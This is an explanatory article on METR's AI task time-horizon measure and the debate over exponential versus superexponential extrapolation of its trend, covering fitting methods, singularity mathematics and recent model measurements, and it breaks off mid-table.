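# Superexponential extrapolation of AI task time horizons, and the case against it

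## What a time horizon is and how its growth is measured

An AI system's time horizon measures how hard a task it can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. An AI with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human expert an hour. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Forecasters soon began extending that trend to estimate when AI might do weeks or months of skilled work without help.

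Forecasters disagree about how to extend the trend. The simplest method holds the doubling time constant, which makes the growth exponential. Other forecasts, most prominently the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, project superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. This can bring the projected date of human-level AI much closer. Both approaches start from the same small set of data points.

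Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems scored by how many a model solves. Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty, so models fail nearly every problem at first, then pass nearly every one within a few years, and the score stops being informative. GPT-2, a 2019 model that could do little more than continue a text, shares hardly any tests with a 2025 model that writes working software. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the time-horizon measure, described the aim as finding a single vertical axis on which to plot both models.

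### The tasks and their human times

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, an existing METR collection, and take from one minute to about 30 hours. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute, and finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a financial testing program with custom graphics-chip code takes eight hours. The remaining seven tasks, from a suite called RE-Bench, are open-ended machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. A program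 scores every task.

METR then needed a human time for each task. For the HCAST tasks, it hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for finishing and for speed. Of roughly 460 attempts, 286 were successful and usable. The length of a task is the geometric mean of its successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Completion times tend to differ by ratios, and the geometric mean limits the effect of one very slow person on the result.

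METR ignores failed human attempts because, as Rein told AXRP, a success is better evidence of how long a task takes. Someone who fails may have lacked experience with a particular tool, got bored, or given up early to move on to the next paid task. Leaving out failures probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR had no usable human time, so its researchers estimated one.

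### From success rates to a horizon

An AI agent, in this setting, is a model plus a scaffold: software that lets the model run commands, see what happened and try again. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task and recorded every run as a success or a failure. Where a task had a sliding score, they set the pass mark at human-level performance. Agents did well on the short tasks and worse as the tasks got longer, and for each model the researchers drew a smooth curve through that decline:

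p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted to the model's record. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen.

The formula comes from item response theory, a set of methods for scoring exams. These methods estimate the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together from the same answers, and they express ability in arbitrary units. METR replaced question difficulty with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete the task. This gives an agent's ability in minutes, which is most of the measure's appeal. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that a dozen variations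 on a crossword puzzle do not count as a dozen independent tests.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average β of roughly 0.6 on METR's original tasks, using base-2 logarithms, so log h − log t is the number of doublings between the two lengths. To show how to read the curve, we can use an imaginary agent with that β and an h of 60 minutes.

| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
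|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half. The 80% horizon can be calculated from the same curve, without a second experiment. σ returns 0.8 when its input is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour, or about 12 minutes.

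The fivefold gap in the example is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in early 2025, the figures were about 15 minutes and 59 minutes. Someone who needs a dependable agent would care about the 15 minutes, and even an 80% success rate is poor for many jobs. Extending the imaginary agent's curve would put its 99% horizon at around 18 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because, it says, they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the estimate.

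### Common misreadings

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon refer to how long tasks take a human, not how long an AI can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which the group publishes its measurements, explicitly rejects the second reading. It adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and have less to look up. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the time an agent takes does not enter the calculation. An agent that ran all week and failed would get no credit for the time it spent, and one that finished an eight-hour task in ten minutes would get the same credit as one that took an afternoon.

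A 50% time horizon of two hours means something between being able to do half of all two-hour tasks and having an even chance on each of them. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

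A long task also has to be a single coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could split them up. What METR means by a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A horizon measured on software tasks may not hold for law or biology, and the human in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to a project veteran.

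### From horizons to a trend

After estimating each model's 50% horizon, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line. They included only frontier models, meaning those among the best of their time, which left 12 released between 2019 and 2025.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios rather than equal differences, so the step from one minute to two minutes is as tall as the step from one hour to two hours. This makes short and long horizons visible on the same chart. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, against nearly an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet eleven months later. On an ordinary chart tall enough to show the hour, the six minutes would be near the bottom, and the few seconds that GPT-2 could manage would be invisible. A logarithmic scale also turns a constant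 doubling time into a straight line whose slope is the number of doublings per year. If the doubling time shrinks, the line bends upward, and most of the argument over superexponential growth is about whether such a bend exists.

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days, which is growth by a factor of about 3.4 each year. The first version of the paper gave 212 days, and people commonly round both figures to seven months. The 80% horizons were much shorter but doubled at about the same rate. This is expected if β stays roughly the same from one model to the next, because the 80% horizon is then roughly the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model.

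The 207-day doubling time has a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons grow by a factor of 4.6 a year at the fast end of that interval and 2.9 at the slow end. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of a study, would produce intervals containing the true value 95% of the time. METR could not repeat the study with fresh tasks, so it imitated repetition with the bootstrap. A computer drew 10,000 new samples from the existing task families, tasks and runs, allowing repeats, and recalculated the doubling time for each. The spread of the results gives the interval. It reflects chance variation in which tasks METR included and how the runs went, but not the possibility that software tasks are a poor guide to other work or that a straight line is the wrong shape for the trend.

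METR's method for estimating time horizons does not build in their growth. Nguyen and Fithian, who make many criticisms of how METR estimates individual horizons, note that release dates play no part in that estimate. Dates enter only when someone plots the results, so the straight line is a finding about the models and the tasks.

### Why METR trusts the slope more than the points

The horizon of any single model is quite uncertain. Tasks that take humans the same amount of time vary a lot in how hard they are for AI, and a suite that happened to contain easy ones would overstate every model's horizon. If every horizon were measured at twice its true length, every point on the logarithmic chart would move up by the same distance, and the slope of the line through them would stay the same. This is why Kwa and colleagues put more confidence in the doubling time than in any single model's horizon.

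It also limits how much a measurement error can distort a forecast. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a plain-language summary with the same title as the paper, estimates that horizons wrong by a factor of ten would shift the arrival of a given capability by only around two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take a little under 23 months at 207 days each. An error in the doubling time matters much more. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, growth from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 to a one-month horizon takes 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon adds about seven months, while doubling the doubling time adds another 4.8 years.

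A reanalysis from November 2026 supports the distinction. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through METR's calculation and tried several ways of treating it. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons were much less stable. Counting the failed human attempts, for example, raised them by 28 to 47%.

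But this protection works only against errors that affect all models alike, and some don't. METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less, which changes the slope of the trend line. The newest models are also the hardest to measure, because the suite has few tasks long enough to challenge them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR, cites a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Evidence for an upward bend has to come from the most recent models, whose horizons are the least certain.

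### The exponential baseline

Kwa and colleagues also extrapolated their trend line and projected that AI would reach a 50% horizon of one month, or 167 hours of work, between late 2028 and early 2031. By a rough calculation from the figures above, growing from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes to 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. At 207 days each, these take 4.2 years, so counting from February 2025, the horizon would reach one month in the spring of 2029.

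The researchers chose an exponential because it fitted very well with only two adjustable numbers. A straight line on an ordinary scale fitted poorly, as did a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Because they had only 12 data points, they thought more flexible curves were more likely to fit noise than to predict anything.

The superexponential forecasts depart from this baseline projection, and later measurements show faster growth than it implied. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), describes those capabilities as also getting harder to measure. Growth can be faster than projected without accelerating, though. In September 2025, Rein told AXRP that his low-confidence guess was that models since 2024 were on a steeper but still straight line, with a doubling time of about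 four months.

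## The mathematics of a shrinking doubling time

The steeper straight line that Rein guessed at is one of several shapes that would put horizons ahead of the 2019–2025 trend. Four types of formula matter most in the debate, and they differ in what happens to the doubling time. In these formulas, H is the time horizon, H₀ is the horizon at the starting date, t is the time since then, and D is the time the first doubling takes.

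Exponential growth follows the formula H = H₀ × 2^(t/D), where D is the doubling time. A kinked exponential consists of two exponentials that meet at some date, the second with a shorter doubling time. The doubling time changes only at the kink, so anyone forecasting from a later date can use the plain exponential formula with the shorter D.

A trend can also bend smoothly. The simplest way to write such a bend makes the logarithm of the horizon quadratic in time:

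log₂ H = log₂ H₀ + at + bt²

When b is above zero, the growth rate rises by the same amount every month. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) considers a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If that pattern continued, the quantity would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would be about 1,300 times larger after a year and about three trillion times larger after two.

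The curve in *AI 2027* bends differently, with each doubling taking a fixed fraction r of the time the previous one took. The scenario's forecasters set r at 0.9, so after a ten-month doubling the next ones would take 9, 8.1 and about 7.3 months. These times form a geometric sequence, so "geometric curve" is a convenient name.

Only the geometric curve has a finite-time singularity, a date at which the formula goes to infinity. The exponential, kinked and quadratic formulas give a finite answer for any date, though it may be enormous. This is less obvious for the quadratic curve, because its doubling time also shrinks towards zero. But the length of its late doublings is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n counts the doublings, so the 400th takes about half as long as the 100th. The sum of these times grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take forever.

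Ord gives a general test for whether a growing quantity reaches a singularity, meaning that it becomes infinite in finite time. It does if the time needed for each small gain, summed all the way to infinity, comes to a finite total. A quantity whose percentage growth rate is proportional to its own logarithm grows as an exponential of an exponential but has no singularity, while a growth rate proportional to the square of that logarithm produces one. Economists usually model accelerating growth by making the growth rate proportional to a power of the current level, and all superexponential growth in that family leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of family.

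### How the geometric curve reaches infinity

If the first doubling takes D, the second takes rD, the third r²D, and so on. The time for n doublings is

t = D(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = D(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

The short form comes from multiplying the series in brackets by r, which moves every term along one place. Subtracting the result from the original series leaves only 1 − rⁿ. Since r is below 1, rⁿ falls towards zero as n grows, so infinitely many doublings take

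T* = D/(1 − r)

With r = 0.9, T* is ten times the first doubling time. After n doublings, the time left until T* is rⁿT*, so each doubling takes a tenth of the remaining time.

To get the horizon at a given date, rearrange the formula to rⁿ = 1 − t/T*, solve for n and put the answer into H = H₀ × 2ⁿ:

H(t) = H₀(1 − t/T*)^(−1/ε), where ε = −log₂ r

For r = 0.9, ε is about 0.152 and 1/ε is about 6.6. Halfway to T*, the horizon is about 96 times its starting value. Nine-tenths of the way there, it is nearly four million times its starting value.

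The same curve solves a differential equation:

dH/dt = cH^(1+ε)

When ε is zero, H grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. When ε is above zero, the percentage rate rises with H. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies that rate by 2^ε, which equals 1/r, or about 1.11 when r is 0.9, so the next doubling takes 90% as long. Models in which AI speeds up AI research often use an equation of this form, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

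When r is one half, ε is 1 and the curve is an ordinary hyperbola. Ord retells a 1985 example of this case by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speeds double in two years, and AI researchers running on the faster machines then achieve the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. If the pattern continues, the doubling times sum to four years, so infinitely many doublings occur before the four-year mark.

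The formula stops making sense past T* because the expression in brackets turns negative. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal put 2030 into the equation with *AI 2027*'s numbers and got a complex number, −2542 − 11372i, for the horizon. titotal accepts that such a curve could still serve as an approximation over a short period. One famous prediction of a singularity has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population figures and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026 (Li, Gao and colleagues, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, 2026).

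### An example starting from 16 hours

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, the length above which METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements were unreliable. Suppose also that the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the doubling time in Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update. The table shows how many months the horizon takes to reach various lengths. The quadratic column uses the curve whose first two doublings take the same time as those with r = 0.9.

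| Horizon | Exponential | Quadratic | r = 0.95 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 12.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 25.1 | 19.8 | 21.6 | 18.7 | 16.3 |
| 200,000 hours (a century of work) | 49.0 | 33.1 | 36.2 | 27.4 | 21.4 |
| Infinite | never | never | 72 | 36 | 24 |

The exponential and the r = 0.9 curve reach one working month (167 hours) about six weeks apart. Measurements of single models are too imprecise to detect a gap that small. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covers more than a year of growth at this pace. The gap grows to six months at a working year and nearly two years at a century of work. The quadratic curve is even harder to distinguish from the r = 0.9 curve at one working month, which they reach about three days apart. But at 36 months, when the r = 0.9 curve goes to infinity, the quadratic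 curve is at about 630,000 hours, or three centuries of work.

titotal ran into the same problem with real data. A geometric and a quadratic curve, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted METR's early points about equally well. By 2030 the geometric one had reached infinity and the quadratic one a few months. METR raises a similar objection to fitting a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off. Until some levelling off appears in the data, small changes in the points can move the ceiling enormously. Ord concludes that no measurement over a finite range can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the functional form.

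The date of the singularity depends only on D and r. Cutting the shrinkage from 10% to 5% per doubling delays it from 36 months to 72, although the two curves reach a working month only three weeks apart. The starting horizon has no effect. titotal points out that a curve starting at a nanosecond would still reach a trillion years before the singularity. With the numbers used here, those 95 or so doublings would finish about an hour before the 36 months were up. The horizon an AI needs to replace human programmers therefore has little effect on the forecast date close to a singularity, though it has a large effect on an exponential curve.

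The doublings also have to keep getting shorter without limit. In the r = 0.9 example, the doubling time is 26 days at 200,000 hours and nine days ten doublings later. Ord doubts that anything like this could continue. If progress comes in rounds, with each generation of AI helping to build the next, a singularity requires the length of a round to fall to zero, and to fall fast enough. Training a model or designing a chip may become much faster, but probably not arbitrarily fast. In a related result, Li and colleagues proved that a model in which every improvement takes a fixed time to deploy has no singularity, however short the delay.

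Ord expects that if each round has a minimum length and yields a constant percentage gain, growth will accelerate for a while, settle into a faster exponential, and eventually level off. In hindsight, the first part of that path might well look like a kinked exponential.

### What an infinite horizon could mean

Some quantities can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of reliability. As a machine's error rate falls to zero, its mean time between failures goes to infinity, while its success rate only rises to 100%. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, because a different choice of measure removes it. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves in much the same way. An AI with an infinite horizon could do the benchmark's kind of task, at any length, with perfect reliability. It might still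 lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power.

Under METR's definition, an AI could have an infinite time horizon without being perfect. If it succeeded at 70% of tasks at every length, its success rate would never fall to 50%, so its 50% horizon would be infinite, and it would have no 80% horizon. If its success rate keeps falling towards zero as tasks get longer, however slowly, the horizon is finite.

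By this standard, people have finite horizons too. Kwa and colleagues calculated their human test-takers' horizon the same way as the models' and got about 1.5 hours, although the test-takers were paid for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low, for the same reasons they exclude failed attempts from the task times. Still, an AI could match those people at every task length and have only a finite horizon.

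The case for an infinite horizon is stronger if AIs are scored relative to humans, so that an AI passes at a given task length when it does at least as well as humans who have that much time. An AI that beats people at every length then has an infinite horizon by definition. Kwa and colleagues grant that artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human abilities, "could technically have an infinite time horizon". *AI 2027* used this idea to argue for superexponential growth. As titotal notes, it also conceded that METR scores models on absolute success, so the horizon might never become infinite. titotal rejects the idea more firmly, arguing that an infinite horizon, taken literally, refers to a task that a person could finish only with infinite time.

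### When improvements arrive at random

All these curves are smooth, whereas improvements in AI arrive separately and at irregular intervals. Li and colleagues built a random version of the equation dH/dt = cH^(1+ε), in which H is the quality of AI software rather than a time horizon. In its simplest form, each improvement multiplies quality by the same factor, and the average wait for the next one gets shorter as quality rises. For illustration, they took ε = 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months from a September 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues. With that ε, each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the last, which is much stronger acceleration than in *AI 2027*.

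A "doubling time of 4.5 months" is ambiguous when growth accelerates. It could mean the time quality would take to double if it kept rising by the same absolute amount each month, in which case the smooth curve reaches infinity after 11.5 months. If it means the time to double at the current percentage growth rate, the curve reaches infinity after 16.7 months. If it means the time the next doubling will actually take, which is the definition of D in T* = D/(1 − r), the curve reaches infinity after 19 months.

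METR calculates its doubling times from the slopes of lines fitted to past data, so they describe the average pace of past doublings. If the last three doublings on a curve with r = 0.9 took 3.6 months on average, the next would take only 2.9 months, and the singularity would come after 29 months instead of 36.

In Li and colleagues' model, randomness affects when a singularity happens, but not whether it does. If each improvement raises quality by 1%, the singularity has a 90% chance of happening in 15.5 to 17.9 months. That range widens to 9.7 to 31.9 months if each improvement doubles quality, and to 6.9 to 57 months if each multiplies it by ten. When each improvement doubles quality, the standard deviation of the remaining time stays at 37% of its average as the singularity approaches.

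When ε is uncertain, even a modest chance of very weak acceleration adds a long tail of late dates, because D/(1 − r) is huge when r is close to 1. Li and colleagues tried a distribution of ε values that matches one published estimate of how strongly AI research accelerates itself. Among the cases that end in a singularity, the median wait was about 17 months but the mean was infinite, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten.

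They also asked how early an observer could tell accelerating growth from steady exponential growth, making the problem as easy as they could. The observer sees exactly when every improvement arrives, knows the starting rate, and knows how much each improvement would speed up the next if growth were accelerating. The observer then decides once, with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction. If each improvement is 1%, the observer needs 130 improvements, which take 6.6 months on average and leave about ten months before the singularity. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs nine, which take 17.3 months on average and leave less than two months.

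Weaker acceleration takes more doublings to detect. With r = 0.9, Li and colleagues' approximate formula gives about 14 doublings. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would by then be around 260,000 hours, 28 months into the 36. The comparison is rough, because waiting times in their model vary widely and METR's trend has looked more regular. But forecasters have only uncertain measurements of a few models, and they do not know r in advance. Li and colleagues showed that if the observer knows only that growth might be accelerating by some unknown amount, no fixed number of improvements guarantees detection, because the acceleration could always be too slight to show.

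## Has the doubling time been shrinking?

Published estimates of the doubling time have fallen by almost half since METR's first paper, from 207 days to about 110 days (3.6 months). But METR changed its tasks during that period, and the estimates are based on different models and dates.

METR's original tasks and results are called Time Horizon 1.0, or TH1. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most TH1 tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, which leaves little room to test stronger models. TH1.1 replaced TH1 in January 2026, adding more long tasks and dropping some flawed ones. Three of the estimates below are from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, August 2025).

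| Estimate by | Models | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 12 frontier models, 2019–2025 | TH1 | 207 days |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2023–2025 | TH1 without tasks under a minute | 172 days |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 | TH1 | 143 days |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 | TH1 without tasks under a minute | about 90 days |
| Greenblatt | long-run trend | TH1 | 210 days |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | TH1 | 185 days |
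| Greenblatt | January to August 2025 | TH1 | 135 days |
| METR | since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days |
| METR | since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days |
| Kinniment and colleagues | up to late 2026 | November 2026 update | about 110 days |

The three estimates of the doubling time for 2024 range from about 90 to 185 days, a spread about as wide as the whole fall from 207 to 110 days. Small decisions, such as how to date a model, account for some of the spread. Greenblatt used public release dates, which put OpenAI's o3 in 2025, although OpenAI had announced it in December 2024. Using the announcement date would move some of the fast growth from his 2025 estimate into his 2024 one.

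Even if every estimate used the same tasks, a single change of pace could make the estimates fall over time. Suppose the doubling time was 240 days until the start of 2024 and 120 days afterwards. A line fitted only to models from before the change gives 240 days. A line fitted to models from both periods gives 160 days if half the time it covers falls after the change, and about 130 if three-quarters does. A line fitted only to the later models gives 120. Published in that order, the four estimates would look like steady acceleration.

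Changing the tasks can affect the measured doubling time just as much. For models since 2023, METR's doubling time was 165 days on the old task suite, TH1, and 131 days on the new one, TH1.1. The new tasks lowered the horizons of some older models and raised those of newer ones. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from nine minutes to four, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. Between those two models, the horizon doubled about every 150 days on the old tasks and every 120 days on the new ones.

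Errors in the human times can also steepen a trend. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes from open-source projects, they got a doubling time of only about 70 days. The human times were annotators' estimates. Four fixes that annotators had put at under 15 minutes took METR's testers 33 minutes on average. If the easy tasks take longer than their labels indicate, the weak early models had longer horizons than calculated, and horizons have grown more slowly since then than the trend implies.

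The time-horizon scale may also have made the models of 2024 look more capable than they were. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, and the time horizons of frontier models rose through most of that range between early 2023 and late 2024.

The November 2026 figure isn't simply the next point in the TH1.1 series, because METR considers TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the leading models were almost certainly past that by late 2026. The drop to 3.6 months also isn't large. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis of TH1.1, estimates the doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

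### Which hyperbola did METR reject?

In Kwa and colleagues' comparison, the exponential fit much better than the hyperbola, accounting for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² ≥ 0.96). METR still cites this comparison when people ask why it doesn't fit a superexponential curve, although the comparison includes models only up to March 2025.

The researchers do not give the formula of their hyperbola, but they probably used the ordinary one, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This is the geometric curve with ε, which sets the strength of the acceleration, fixed at 1. The hyperbola's poor fit is strong evidence for this. The geometric curve approaches an exponential as ε falls towards zero, so if they had let ε vary, the curve could have matched the exponential almost exactly and would not have fitted badly.

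An ordinary hyperbola was never likely to fit the data. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 59 minutes six years later, an increase of about 1,800 times. An ordinary hyperbola through those two points reaches infinity about 30 hours after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release. It also puts the horizon at only four seconds halfway through the period, when GPT-3.5 was already at 36 seconds. Rejecting this curve is therefore very weak evidence against *AI 2027*'s r = 0.9.

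The researchers also considered a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially, but decided against using it or other flexible curves. A double exponential includes the plain exponential as a special case, so it would fit the same data at least as well.

### Four recent models

The case for acceleration looks strongest in the models that followed. METR's horizons for the first two models below are from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the last is from Cotra. The final column shows the days between releases divided by the number of doublings.

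| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 197 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 101 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 55 days |

If the point estimates are right, the doubling time almost halved at each step, a much faster decline than in *AI 2027*. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon were 5.3 hours, the last doubling time would be 529 days instead of 55, and there would be no acceleration.

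The last step, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, also crosses from TH1 to TH1.1. The change of tasks matters little here, because Cotra's figure for Opus 4.5, about five hours, is close to METR's TH1.1 figure. Growing from five hours to 12 in 73 days gives a doubling time of 58 days. If we instead start from METR's first TH1.1 figure for Opus 4.5, 5 hours 20 minutes, the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval would mean no improvement, and the top would mean a doubling time of about 20 days.

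These extremes somewhat overstate the uncertainty, because both models attempted the same tasks and some of the error cancels out. Less of it cancels at this end of the scale, because the longest tasks largely determine Opus 4.6's lead and there are few of them. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the Opus 4.6 horizon by 40% but barely changed most other models' horizons. With that reduction, the last doubling time becomes about 140 days.

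The doubling times also depend on which models are included. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before Opus 4.5, and METR measured its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. Adding it to the table replaces the 101-day doubling time between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 with one of 430 days followed by one of six. The first doubling time, between o3 and GPT-5, is also uncertain. Kwa and colleagues' revised paper lists o3's horizon as 110 minutes rather than 92, which would lengthen that doubling time from 197 days to 357.

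Calculating the doubling time from one short gap and one small improvement magnifies errors in both, so it is safer to measure across the whole table. From o3 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 99 days, or every 165 days if Opus 4.6's horizon was at the bottom of its interval. Both rates are faster than the original trend, but a single average can't show whether the pace was still increasing.

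### How much depends on a single model

A frontier series contains less information than its number of points suggests. Only seven of the 12 models in Kwa and colleagues' trend came out in 2024 or 2025. Some are successive versions from one company, such as the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that probably share much of their training. All the models were tested on the same tasks, so the same quirks in those tasks affect many of the points.

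Selecting only frontier models can also distort the trend, because a model is more likely to qualify if its horizon is overestimated. The next model then has to beat an inflated record, so growth seems to speed up if its horizon is overestimated too and to stall if it isn't. METR cautions against treating its measurements as a complete record of the best models. By May 2026, it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

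o3 was the first model to stand out clearly. Kwa and colleagues found it above the long-run trend with p = 0.006, meaning that a result at least that far from the line would come up about six times in a thousand if the trend were unchanged. Scoring tasks by degree instead of pass or fail did not remove the gap. This is good evidence that something had changed by early 2025. But among 12 models that each had a six-in-a-thousand chance of looking this unusual, the chance that at least one would is about 7%. A single high point also can't distinguish a faster trend from a one-time jump.

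A leave-one-out test drops each model in turn and refits the curve to see how much the answer changes. A rough version fits the quadratic curve to METR's horizons for 11 leading models from GPT-2 to o3, with t in years. A positive b, the coefficient of t², means superexponential growth.

| Model left out | b | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.22 |
| GPT-2 | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.34 |
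| GPT-3.5 | 0.07 | −0.06 to 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.26 |
| o3 | 0.08 | −0.04 to 0.20 |

The best estimate of the acceleration is positive in every fit. With all 11 models, the fitted doubling time falls from about 330 days in early 2019 to 150 in April 2025. But the interval for the acceleration just includes zero, so these data are also compatible with no acceleration. Dropping GPT-4 makes the acceleration statistically significant, while dropping GPT-3.5 makes it much weaker. The intervals are calculated as if every horizon were an exact and independent measurement, so the real uncertainty is greater.

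The slope is easier to estimate than a bend because it depends mainly on how far the horizon rose between 2019 and 2025. A bend depends on how far the models in the middle fall below a line joining the two ends, so an error at either end matters much more. The data at the early end are weak. GPT-2 could not run in METR's agent software, so the researchers gave it zero on every longer task. Its two-second horizon comes from a 40% success rate on the shortest tasks, some of them multiple-choice questions with a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly.

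This small uncertainty in b has a large effect on forecasts. The quadratic curve reaches a one-month horizon in August 2029 at the bottom of the interval for all 11 models, and in March 2027 at the top.

### One change of pace, or a continuing curve?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a fuller comparison than METR's. It fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability and scored each curve on how well it predicted data left out of the fit. This is a fairer test than how closely a curve matches the data it was fitted to, because a flexible curve can follow noise and then predict badly.

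Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up compared with a single straight trend from 2023. They were the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a mathematics index, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across the three, two separate straight lines predicted best. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the speed-up to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

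Two separate lines need not meet, so they allow for a sudden jump as well as a change of slope. In August 2025, Greenblatt thought the data fitted a one-time jump at o3, with growth since then closer to its historical rate. He expected doubling times of about 170 days over the following two years. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months or less, which looks more like a lasting change of slope.

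*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports a less decisive result on TH1.1. Four curve shapes fit the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Their scores for predicting held-out data differed by at most about six points on a logarithmic scale, which the analysis treats as a tie.

The four models from the earlier table show why the shapes are hard to separate. The next table compares these models' horizons, in hours, with three curves that pass through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025. The single exponential and the r = 0.9 curve also pass through GPT-2's two seconds. The kinked exponential doubles every 131 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards.

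| Model | Measured | Single exponential | Kinked exponential | r = 0.9 |
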